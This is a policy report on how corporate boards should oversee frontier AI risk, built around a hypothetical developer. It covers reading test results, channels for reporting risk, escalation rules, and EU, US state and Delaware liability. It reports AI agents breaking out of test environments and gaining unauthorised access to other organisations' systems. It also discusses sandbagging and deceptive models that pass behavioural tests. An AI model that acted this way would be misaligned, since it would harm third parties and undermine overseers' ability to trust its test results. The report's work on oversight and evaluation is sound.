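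## How much do directors need to know about AI?

When Larkfield's risk committee votes on a release, its three members have to judge whether they can rely on the test results. Most non-executive directors have never run such a test.

### What the Code and the Seoul text require

Neither Commitment 8 of the Code nor the glossary's definition of a management body sets a test of knowledge or experience for the directors who oversee systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires "suitable" executives to own the risks and allows a "suitable" independent body to oversee them, but it doesn't apply the word to a committee of directors. A company would still struggle to defend a committee that couldn't follow the reports, because the arrangement has to be appropriate for the risks. The AI Office would have to base any challenge to such a committee on that very general wording.

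The Seoul commitments are vaguer still. The UK government summarised them as ensuring "accountable governance structures", and the commitments themselves don't mention boards, let alone what directors should know.

The Code is much stricter about the people who test models. An evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being tested, so a team that tests whether a model can help make pathogens needs expertise in both biology and AI models. Under the Code, evaluators can qualify with a PhD, three years of relevant work, or a published test they designed that experts have reviewed or many people use. Outside evaluators also need significant expertise in the risk.

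Part of this difference makes sense, because directors don't run the tests. But careless and careful tests can lead to the same reassuring sentence in a summary, and a director who can't tell them apart provides little oversight.

### How other EU laws test directors

Banks face the most demanding rules. The revised Article 91 of the Capital Requirements Directive, as published by the Council of the European Union, makes a bank responsible for ensuring that each member of its management body has "sufficient knowledge, skills and experience" for the job. The body as a whole also needs "adequate collective knowledge, skills and experience" to understand the bank's activities, the risks it faces and the impacts it creates. Member states had until 10 January 2026 to write the revised directive into national law, according to the European Parliament.

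A bank must assess its directors before they start and periodically afterwards. If someone falls short, the bank must keep them off the board, remove them, or make them suitable, and the supervisor can step in if it doesn't. Directors of significant banks can hold at most four non-executive posts, or one executive and two non-executive posts, which should leave them time to read. Commitment 8 has no comparable vetting requirement.

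Under the collective test, a bank doesn't need a whole board of specialists. National Bank of Belgium's *Collective suitability* lists the areas that members should cover between them, including the main risks and each material activity. For an AI developer, the list might include model training, safety testing, network security and biology. EU guidelines on bank directors (reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, 2021) still require each member to have an appropriate understanding of the areas that a colleague leads but all members are accountable for.

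Article 76 of the same European Union directive sets a similar test for combined committees. A less significant bank may get permission to merge its risk and audit committees, but the members then need the expertise for both. Larkfield's audit committee would also need both kinds of expertise if it took on systemic risk, but its members probably joined because they understand accounts.

For computer risk, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2024), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, expects at least one non-executive director to have recent expertise in technology and security, and regards five years of practical experience as adequate. A briefing by the law firm Skadden, *ECB Mandates Board Expertise in Addressing ICT and Security Risks* (2024), adds that the ECB expects directors to take training at least once a year.

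The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms' computer systems in general. Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Digital operational resilience starts at the top* describes Article 5(4) as crucially important. That provision requires each director to "actively keep up to date" and know enough to judge how computer risk could affect the firm. Directors must also take regular training "commensurate to the ICT risk being managed" (ICT is information and communication technology), as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*.

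Article 20 of NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive for essential and important organisations, relies on training alone. Members of management bodies "are required to follow training" so that they can identify risks and assess how their organisation handles them. NIS2 covers cloud providers, so some directors in the Amazon, Google and Microsoft groups probably have to take this training already. But it would teach them about attacks on their company's services, not attacks that criminals carry out with its models. DORA also focuses on risks to the company itself. Article 91 comes closer to what an AI developer's board needs, because it covers the impacts a bank creates as well as the risks it faces.

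Bank directors may soon have to know about AI. In February 2026 the EU's banking authority (EBA, 2026) and its securities regulator began consulting on new guidelines for assessing directors. Simmons & Simmons' *ESMA and the EBA consult on draft suitability Guidelines under CRD6* links the draft to the AI Act as well as DORA. A bank could therefore have to show that its directors understand AI, while the company that built the bank's AI model does not have to show this about its own directors.

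A board can also get knowledge from an adviser. This works well when directors know what to ask, but they need some knowledge of their own to notice when they should ask something. At Larkfield, every director should understand what a risk tier is and how a test can mislead. At least one member of the risk committee should be able to argue with the testers about their methods. For a report on pathogens, the committee could hire a biologist.

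### Reading a test result

Suppose Larkfield tests a new model on 40 hacking tasks. The company's safety framework sets the danger threshold at 20 solved tasks, and the model solves 17. Larkfield reports to the risk committee that the model is below the threshold. A director who knows nothing about testing will probably move on to the next item.

A better-informed director would ask how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task in one attempt, it has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), provided the attempts are independent. Criminals can often make ten attempts, so a test that allows only one may make the model look much safer than it is. Under the Code, testers must at least match what the relevant attackers could get out of the model, and give it the kind of tools it will have in real products.

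The director should also ask why the model failed the other 23 tasks. The Code expects companies to give testers enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. If the testing software crashed during six of the failed tasks, the model might have scored as high as 23 on a working test.

The model may also have detected the test and under-performed, which researchers call sandbagging. Samwald and colleagues count this as deception. Testers can look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning, but that helps only if the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answers. They can also disguise the tasks as ordinary work, or train the model further on similar tasks to bring out an ability it hasn't shown.

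The safety margin of three tasks is smaller than it looks, because 40 tasks is a small sample. If the tasks are representative of the hacking that worries the company, a score of 17 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 58% (a 95% confidence interval), a range that includes the 50% threshold. Testing four times as many tasks would roughly halve this range, but it wouldn't correct for too few attempts or a model that held back.

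Campos and colleagues want tests to estimate the upper limit of what a model can do. They point out that better prompts and new tools can make a model more capable after training, so the director should ask what Larkfield plans to add before the next round of tests. They also want experts to base thresholds on estimates of real-world harm, though they accept this is still difficult. A score below 20 isn't very reassuring if nobody at Larkfield can explain what a model that solves 19 tasks could help a criminal do.

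Somebody outside the company should have checked the result. The Code requires independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one that already counts as safe, or the company has searched and can't find anyone qualified. If it can't find anyone, the company has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If outsiders did evaluate the model, the director should ask whether they could use the version with the fewest safeguards. Campos and colleagues propose that outsiders both vet the test plan and run their own tests.

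The director doesn't have to be able to run any of these tests, but does have to recognise a weak answer.

| Question | Weak answer | Stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many attempts did the model get? | One per task, as usual | Ten per task, by which point extra attempts had stopped helping |
| Why did it fail the other tasks? | They were too hard | Engineers read the failed runs and found no crashes or refusals |
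| Did it recognise the test? | It never said so | Its score didn't change when testers disguised the tasks or trained it on similar ones |
| Is the margin wide enough? | The score is below the threshold | Even the top of the plausible range is below the threshold |
| Who checked? | Another team read the report | An outside laboratory ran its own tests and got a similar result |

Larkfield can't give the stronger answer about the margin with a result of 17 out of 40. The committee should ask for more tasks or treat the model as if it had reached the threshold.

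### Who oversees OpenAI and Anthropic

Some members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could ask most of these questions without help. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are AI researchers, and Paul Nakasone used to head the National Security Agency. None of the three is a biologist, so they may need advice on a test for dangerous pathogens.

Most trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are generalists. Neil "Buddy" Shah comes from global health, Richard Fontaine from national security, and Ben Bernanke, who joined in July 2026, from central banking (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

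Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026, is the trust's first physicist. He is best known for work showing that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024 and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. Stubbs isn't an AI researcher, but he uses AI tools in his research every day and has written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when a model can give different answers to the same question. A director needs the same caution when a report gives one score from one round of tests.

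Anthropic's trustees need less technical knowledge than OpenAI's committee, because their main power is to choose directors. They still have to know enough to recognise a candidate who understands the tests and to follow the risk reports that the company sends them.

### Experts and generalists

Researchers' proposals don't settle how many technical experts a board needs. In METR's example framework, members of the overseeing committee have enough expertise in risk, which isn't the same as expertise in AI. Campos and colleagues set no expertise requirement for directors, but they want risk experts inside the company to advise and challenge senior managers, and a central risk team to prepare information for the board. This is sensible, but a board that knows little about AI can't tell when those experts have stopped challenging managers.

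The case against appointing technical experts is that they may share the industry's blind spots. Someone who has spent ten years building language models may trust the usual tests because everyone in the field uses them. Such a person may also own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. Copying the ECB's guideline of five years' practical experience could make this worse, because many people with that much recent experience of frontier models probably gained it at a handful of companies.

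Generalists can have ties to a company too. Kahn reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left Anthropic's trust in August 2026 to become the company's chief global affairs officer. This doesn't mean he was a lenient trustee, but it shows that excluding technical experts wouldn't prevent such ties. A rule barring trustees from joining the company for a few years after they leave the trust would be more effective.

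The bigger problem is that generalists may defer to management. A board of former politicians and finance chiefs could ask every question in the table and still accept the weak answers, especially from a confident head of research. They may be better than a scientist at noticing that nobody has disagreed, or that the person presenting the results gets a bonus if the model launches on time, but that skill doesn't help them with a technical flaw they don't see.

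Deference seems a more serious danger than conflicts of interest for a board with no technical members, because a company can screen an expert for shares and job offers but can't quickly teach a generalist to understand a test. Article 91 requires a bank's directors to have knowledge and, as a separate requirement, "independence of mind". Larkfield could also require both, and turn down a brilliant researcher who owns stock in a rival.

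It should also avoid relying on a single expert. If one of the committee's three members is a machine learning professor, the other two may defer to the professor instead of to the managers. Two specialists from different fields are more likely to disagree in front of the third member. They don't both have to come from AI. When a field is new, the Code accepts evaluators from another field whose knowledge transfers directly, and Larkfield could apply the same standard to a director who has spent years defending hospital networks.

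### Advisers, money and training

Even a well-chosen committee will sometimes need technical help. Campos and colleagues note that internal auditors may lack technical expertise, so most industries bring in outside auditors as well. Larkfield's committee could keep an adviser on call, but it should choose, pay and dismiss the adviser itself. An adviser who also earns large fees from the research team has a reason to judge that team's work leniently.

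The committee therefore needs its own budget, and it can cite Measure 8.2 when asking for one. In the example, the committee could pay an outside laboratory to run more hacking tasks before the vote without asking the chief executive for the money.

Training is cheaper and is the only one of these remedies that reaches every director. The ECB's minimum of once a year seems too infrequent for frontier AI, because the Code generally requires companies to update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months. DORA's approach of matching the training to the risk would suit AI companies better. Larkfield could train its directors before each vote on a new risk tier, and again when its testers change their methods.

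Outsiders should run at least some of the directors' training sessions, because Larkfield's researchers, who know the models best, will pass on their own assumptions along with the facts. A useful exercise would be to give the directors an old test report that contains a serious mistake and see whether anyone finds it.

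## How should risk information reach the board?

Larkfield's directors can question a test report only if it reaches them, and the executives who send most reports also choose what to leave out. A board can also hear from a risk officer who reports to it directly, internal audit, outside assessors and staff who raise concerns. Someone can filter information in each of these channels too, so the board is safer if a different person controls each one.

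### Reports from executives

A warning can be lost on its way to the board even when no one lies and everyone could defend their edits. Suppose a tester at Larkfield writes a 60-page report on the hacking tests. The model solved 17 of the 40 tasks, the testing software crashed during six others, and the tester thinks the score is probably too low. The team's manager mentions the crashes but cuts the tester's opinion as speculation. The head of research, who has ten pages for all of the model's risks, keeps only the score. The chief executive's slide for the board has a green circle next to the word "cyber", which gives the directors the wrong impression.

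Schuett adds a less innocent possibility, that executives tell directors what they think the directors want to hear.

Company policies differ on whether the board receives reports without asking for them. Anthropic's board receives a Risk Report every three to six months. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has a short executive summary followed by long arguments about particular dangers. OpenAI promises briefings on major releases but otherwise relies more on directors to ask for information. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from the company's leadership, but the *Preparedness Framework* sets no timetable for them.

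A right to ask for reports helps directors only if they suspect that something has happened. Anthropic's three-month schedule is better because directors don't have to ask, though a lot can go wrong between reports. At both companies, the people who prepare the reports work for the executives the board is supposed to oversee.

### What OpenAI's board said it wasn't told

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and staff and investors forced his return four days later. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, as Stokel-Walker recounts, but gave no examples at the time. According to press reports that Schuett cites with some caution, the directors felt Altman had lied to them and withheld information. Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

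The law firm WilmerHale carried out the later review and blamed a breakdown in trust. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm also concluded that Altman's conduct hadn't required the board to remove him. OpenAI didn't publish the full report. People still disagree about whether Altman misled the directors about anything important or the directors read too much into poor communication.

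The case is better evidence about the board's sources of information than about Altman's honesty. Schuett found no public sign that frontier developers had a chief risk officer or an internal audit team, so OpenAI's directors probably had nobody whose job was to check a particular statement for them. Such a person might have given them evidence to show the staff, or might have cleared Altman before the board acted, so chief executives also have a reason to want these checks.

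### A risk officer who can reach the directors

If Larkfield's risk officer can speak to the risk committee without permission, a warning no longer has to get past the head of research and the chief executive. The officer should attend every committee meeting and spend the last half hour of each one alone with the directors, so that nobody has to explain why they want a private session.

The risk officer then controls what risk information reaches the board, and may soften a finding to stay on good terms with the research team or to protect a bonus that depends on the chief executive. Requiring the committee's consent to dismiss the officer helps with the pressure from the chief executive, but not with the officer's wish to get along with the research team.

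A dispute about OpenAI shows how much can depend on one person. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The newspaper hasn't withdrawn its report.

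Whichever account is right, Jain is the person who sees all three areas. This could work well if Jain reports directly to the Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI didn't address that in its reply. If the information goes through the company's leadership instead, a biologist's warning has to go through two people before a director hears it. The committee could reduce the risk of missing such a warning by meeting each of the three research leaders once or twice a year.

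### Internal audit

Schuett argues that frontier developers need internal audit to narrow the gap between what executives know and what directors know. He gives four reasons a developer's own test results may mislead the board, and suggests what an auditor could do about each.

| Why the results may mislead | What an internal auditor could do |
|---|---|
| The company never ran an important test | Examine how it chooses tests, and find out through industry bodies what other developers run |
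| Laboratory results may not carry over to the real world | Predict later test results from early ones and see how often the predictions are right |
| The people who build a model often test it too, and want to ship it | Sit in on discussions of the results and challenge favourable interpretations |
| Most tests look only at behaviour, so a deceptive model could pass | Test how well the model can deceive, if the auditors have the skills |

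Auditors could also hire hackers to attack the company's defences, and could check whether staff follow the safety framework or only appear to.

Schuett accepts that internal audit has limits. It adds friction, which matters at a company that releases a model every few months. Senior managers can capture the auditors, for example if an auditor hopes to move into a better-paid job in the business. The benefits also depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices.

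Gomez and colleagues treat several of these problems as design choices. A company has to decide what the auditors cover, how much technical information they see, whether they are employees or outsiders, and how often they report. Outsiders are more independent, but each one is another person who could leak the company's secrets. Auditors who can't see the test data may be able to confirm only that the paperwork is complete.

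The evidence for internal audit comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors. Auditors can also spot a missing receipt much more easily than a missing test for deception. The proposal is therefore more convincing for checking whether staff followed the safety framework, which takes persistence, than for judging the quality of the tests, which takes research skill.

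### What METR could and couldn't tell Anthropic's directors

Outside assessors are harder for managers to influence, but may see only what the company shows them. In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and that their review was "relatively lightweight".

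They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

A director who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the most useful part, which is why the risk is low. If it is low because the models are limited, the reassurance no longer applies once the company trains a better one. Directors should ask what will keep the risk low then, a question they might not have thought to ask if they had read only the Risk Report.

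A reviewer who sees only the company's report can check little beyond its reasoning. Jurkovic and colleagues had no independent way to find out whether staff had left out an incident. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, but readers would not hear about a review that a company had blocked.

Anthropic has since accepted closer scrutiny. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it cut most of the evidence that the evaluators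 had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. A board that wanted to act on an early warning would need to hear about such a disagreement much sooner.

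None of these reviews appears to be addressed to Anthropic's board. METR published them for the public, and Anthropic presents the arrangement as a way to be publicly accountable. The directors can read the public versions, but they have a good claim to the full text, because Anthropic made the November cuts to keep information from competitors, and that reason doesn't apply to its own board. The directors could ask for the full text and question the evaluators without any managers present.

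Even an outside assessment wouldn't be much like a financial audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. METR also found that much of the evidence in its November assessment had several plausible interpretations. Directors should treat an outside opinion on these questions as a well-informed judgement that could be wrong.

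Outside scrutiny can also help before the assessors have written anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

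### Staff who raise concerns

The people who run the tests may know a report is wrong long before an auditor does. Normally they would tell their manager, who may have written the report. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model is starting to seek power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. He suggests the engineer could go to internal audit, which doesn't answer to management.

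A complaint about the executive responsible for safety needs a way to reach the board without going through that executive. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, staff could anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to tell the board regularly about substantial breaches. The policy also committed Anthropic to protecting staff from retaliation and to having a way to pass reports about the officer's own conduct to one or more directors.

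This exception is sensible, but the policy didn't specify which director would receive the complaint or how soon, which a worried employee would want to know. If every report goes to the same inbox, the officer might read the complaint first. The exception also didn't mention complaints about the chief executive.

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to share their disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a disclosure with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. The law requires this channel only for employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an unrelated product may have to rely on company policy.

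Whoever runs a complaints channel can still filter the complaints, for instance by reducing twelve of them to one line about "some concerns over testing". Larkfield's committee should see the original complaints, with the names removed.

### A breach between board meetings

Measure 9.3 of the Code sets deadlines for Signatories to report serious incidents involving their models to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights obligations. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. They are probably in calendar days, because the Code specifies business days elsewhere.

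Suppose Larkfield's board meets every quarter, and one of its AI agents escapes from a test and copies customer records from another company's servers.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 January | The board holds its quarterly meeting |
| 18 January | The agent breaks into the other company's servers |
| 20 January | Larkfield's staff realise that the agent was involved |
| 25 January | The initial report to the AI Office is due |
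| 1 February | Larkfield has repaired what it can and fixed the cause |
| 2 April | The final report is due, 60 days after the company resolved the incident |
| 10 April | The board holds its next quarterly meeting |

If nobody calls the directors before the meeting, they hear about the breach 80 days after the staff did, when the AI Office already has the final report. If Larkfield took longer to fix the problem, it would also have to update the AI Office at least every four weeks, so two more reports could arrive before the meeting. Different dates would probably not help, because meetings are about 91 days apart and the chance that one falls within any particular five-day period is only about 5.5%.

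The Code sets no deadline for telling the board. Commitment 9, which covers serious incidents, doesn't mention the management body, and the provisions of Commitment 8 on assurance and access to information have no time limits.

Larkfield's head of research is the risk owner who manages the response. That person also ran the test that went wrong and may want to understand fully what happened before telling the directors.

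A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident also doesn't limit how long the company takes to find it. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, and a five-day deadline could not have started before then. Larkfield's directors should therefore ask how the company looks for incidents as well as how quickly it reports them.

### A sample escalation rule

A company can fill the gap with a written rule on when information must go to the directors. The illustration below, for Larkfield, doesn't come from the Code or any company's policy, and a real company would have to adjust the time limits after trying them.

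| Trigger | Who informs whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff suspect that a model was involved in an incident covered by Measure 9.3 | The risk officer informs the chair of the risk committee and the head of internal audit | 24 hours after the first suspicion, or 12 if critical infrastructure is involved |
| The company confirms that the model was involved | The chair calls a meeting of the committee | Within 48 hours |
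| The company sends an incident report to the AI Office | The risk officer sends the committee the same text | The same day |
| Tests can't rule out that a model has reached a new risk tier | The risk officer informs the committee | Three days, and at least a week before any release |
| An executive rejects the risk officer's advice on a systemic risk | The risk officer informs the chair | Before the decision takes effect |
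| An auditor or outside assessor disagrees with a conclusion that the board has received | The auditor or assessor informs the committee directly | Three days |
| Someone complains about the risk officer or the chief executive | The head of internal audit informs the chair, and doesn't tell the person concerned | 48 hours |
| A near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't | The risk officer adds it to a list for the committee | Monthly, or within 24 hours if it resembles an earlier one |

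The sender doesn't need permission to send the message. Managers can add comments but can't delay it, and if the chair doesn't reply within 12 hours, it goes to the other two committee members. The company can report to the AI Office without the committee's approval, because waiting for approval could make it miss the legal deadline.

Under this rule, the chair would learn of the January breach by the 21st, and the committee would meet by the 22nd if staff had confirmed the agent's role on the 20th. The directors could then ask whether similar agents are still running, whether the other company knows, and whether anyone had warned about the test environment. They would have three days left before the initial report was due. The report would give them a useful summary, since it has to cover the harm, the chain of events and the company's response.

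The rule will produce false alarms because suspicion is enough to trigger it. A few unnecessary phone calls each year seem worth it to hear about a real attack 79 days earlier. If the calls come every week, the committee should narrow the triggers itself rather than let executives decide which alarms to report.

### Too much to read

Executives can reasonably object that all these reports would be more than directors could absorb. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report runs to more than 65 pages and rests on eight main claims, some with several parts. A director might also receive an internal audit, three METR reviews and a monthly list of near misses. Too much material can even protect managers, who can later point to a warning that directors were unlikely to notice.

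When auditors, compliance staff and outside assessors all report to the board without coordinating, they examine some risks twice and others not at all. Schuett calls this "assurance fatigue". He proposes that internal audit coordinate the work so that directors can see who has checked each risk and which risks nobody has checked. Many companies find this difficult, often because they haven't clearly separated the jobs involved.

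Coordination reduces duplication, but somebody still has to summarise what remains, and that person also affects what the board sees. An AI model could write the summary quickly, but it shouldn't decide what directors read about its own dangers. Anthropic's report already includes a review by Claude of the risk assessment, and that review may well catch mistakes.

Larkfield could limit each regular report to two pages, covering what has changed, who disagrees, what evidence would change the conclusion and what the directors need to decide. Anyone who disagrees would write the part about their disagreement themselves. The full documents would stay available, much as the EU's second draft would have given supervisors everything the company documented for the authorities. Each quarter, the committee would read one full document, chosen without telling managers in advance, to check whether its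 summary was fair.

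## What happens if a board fails to oversee systemic risk?

If Larkfield's directors never ask about near misses, or ignore the reports they get, the European Commission and several American states can fine the company. The directors' own money is at risk mainly in a Delaware court, where stockholders can sue them for failing to oversee the business.

### What the EU can fine a company for

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act binds every company that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 29 signatories of the safety chapter. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and most other leading American developers, as well as Cohere and IBM, but most are smaller firms that are unlikely ever to train a model the chapter covers. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot aren't on the list, but Article 55 still applies to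 any of them that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU.

The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If Larkfield had yearly sales of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

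Weak board oversight probably couldn't lead to a fine by itself. The requirement to assign oversight comes from the Code, which isn't itself law. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A company could in principle do all of this well without any board oversight.

Suppose Larkfield signs the Code and never sets up its risk committee. It loses the presumption that its responsibilities are clear, and the Commission may examine the rest of its risk work more closely. If that work is poor, the fine would be for failing to assess or reduce the risk. The missing committee would help explain the failure and might make it look more serious.

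Misleading the Commission can lead to a fine more directly, because Article 101 of the Act allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information. If Larkfield told the Commission that its committee was active when it hadn't met for a year, it could be fined for that answer, even though it couldn't be fined for the lack of meetings. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take account of commitments made under a code when it sets a fine. This should help a Signatory that kept its commitments, but it is less clear whether breaking one would increase the fine.

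Article 101 allows the Commission to impose these fines on the company, but not on its directors. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, is stricter. Its Article 20 requires member states to make it possible to hold management bodies liable for certain failures, and the AI Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models. A company might try to recover a fine from its directors, but it would have to do so under company law, which for most frontier developers is Delaware's.

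### The Commission's planned investigations

By 6 December 2026, the Commission hadn't fined anyone under these powers or opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. In October, it sent both companies requests for information after they disclosed that AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the inquiry as the first test of how the EU would enforce its AI rules.

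Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies. It had reportedly asked about the breaches and whether they had affected EU-based organisations. Nothing in these reports suggests that it asked what either company's directors knew.

The Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

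Whether the exemption covers training and internal use matters for boards because directors already have little part in decisions about them. If it does, EU law will give directors less reason to ask for a larger role. If it doesn't, the Commission could ask who approved the tests, and a company whose directors had never discussed them would find that awkward to answer.

### Three American state laws

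California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a national standard in practice, because developers will operate their models in all three states.

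Laws in California, New York and Illinois each require a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the company approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording but requires the description to be "in detail". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follows the California law and adds a yearly outside audit. None of the three requires a board committee, or requires directors to approve the framework.

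| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of directors | They must receive staff disclosures every quarter | None | They must receive staff disclosures every quarter |
| Check on internal governance | None beyond the published description | None beyond the published description | Yearly independent audit of internal controls |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
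| Who can sue for it | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for staff disclosures, 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |

An attorney general can seek these penalties when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about its risks, doesn't report a critical safety incident, or violates its own framework. The penalties all fall on the company, and none of the three laws sets a fine for an inattentive director.

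A board's failure can still cost the company money if the framework includes a promise about the board. California could seek up to $1 million if Larkfield promised that its risk committee would meet before every major release and the committee then skipped a meeting. New York's "in detail" requirement may make it harder for a company to avoid this risk with vague wording. The office that administers the RAISE Act can also add reporting requirements, so it could later ask companies how their directors are involved.

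A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any developer that the main duties cover, and far less for the largest. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the statutes don't specify whether five missed meetings would count as one violation or five.

The Illinois audit may matter more to directors than the penalties. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including "its designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the law's requirements. That could lead an auditor to ask whether Larkfield's risk officer has enough staff and can reach the board. The law doesn't require the auditor to report to the directors, but the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. After that, a director would find it hard to claim ignorance of a problem the auditor had described.

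### The Delaware duty of oversight

Stockholders of a Delaware company can sue its directors for failing to oversee it. The idea comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a health care company, and lawyers still call these suits Caremark claims. The judge in that case called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, according to ACC Docket's *Managing Caremark Risks*. For more than twenty years, Delaware's courts were reluctant to let such claims proceed.

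In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that Caremark sets the conditions for this kind of liability. The law firm Morris James quotes the two ways in which directors can breach the duty:

- They "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls."
- They set up a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", and so kept themselves from learning about problems.

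Both require bad faith, meaning the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Carelessness isn't enough. If Larkfield's committee reads a test report and misses the importance of six crashed runs, it has made a mistake. If the directors agree to stop receiving test reports to avoid knowing what is in them, a court could find bad faith.

Delaware companies' charters usually protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that this protection doesn't cover oversight claims, because courts treat a bad-faith failure to oversee as a breach of the duty of loyalty. The need to show bad faith makes these claims hard to prove, but a director who loses one can owe damages personally.

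Two later cases made the duty stricter for a company's most important risks. The first is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. According to JD Supra, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular process for managers to report on it and no schedule for discussing it. The directors pointed out that the company was subject to official food safety rules and inspections. The court replied, in effect, that the managers' compliance with those rules didn't show that the board was monitoring food safety, and it let the claim proceed.

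The case was about whether the directors had tried to oversee a risk critical to the business. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for learning about such risks, but the court didn't prescribe a particular kind of committee or report. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) argues that the decision wasn't a major change in the law.

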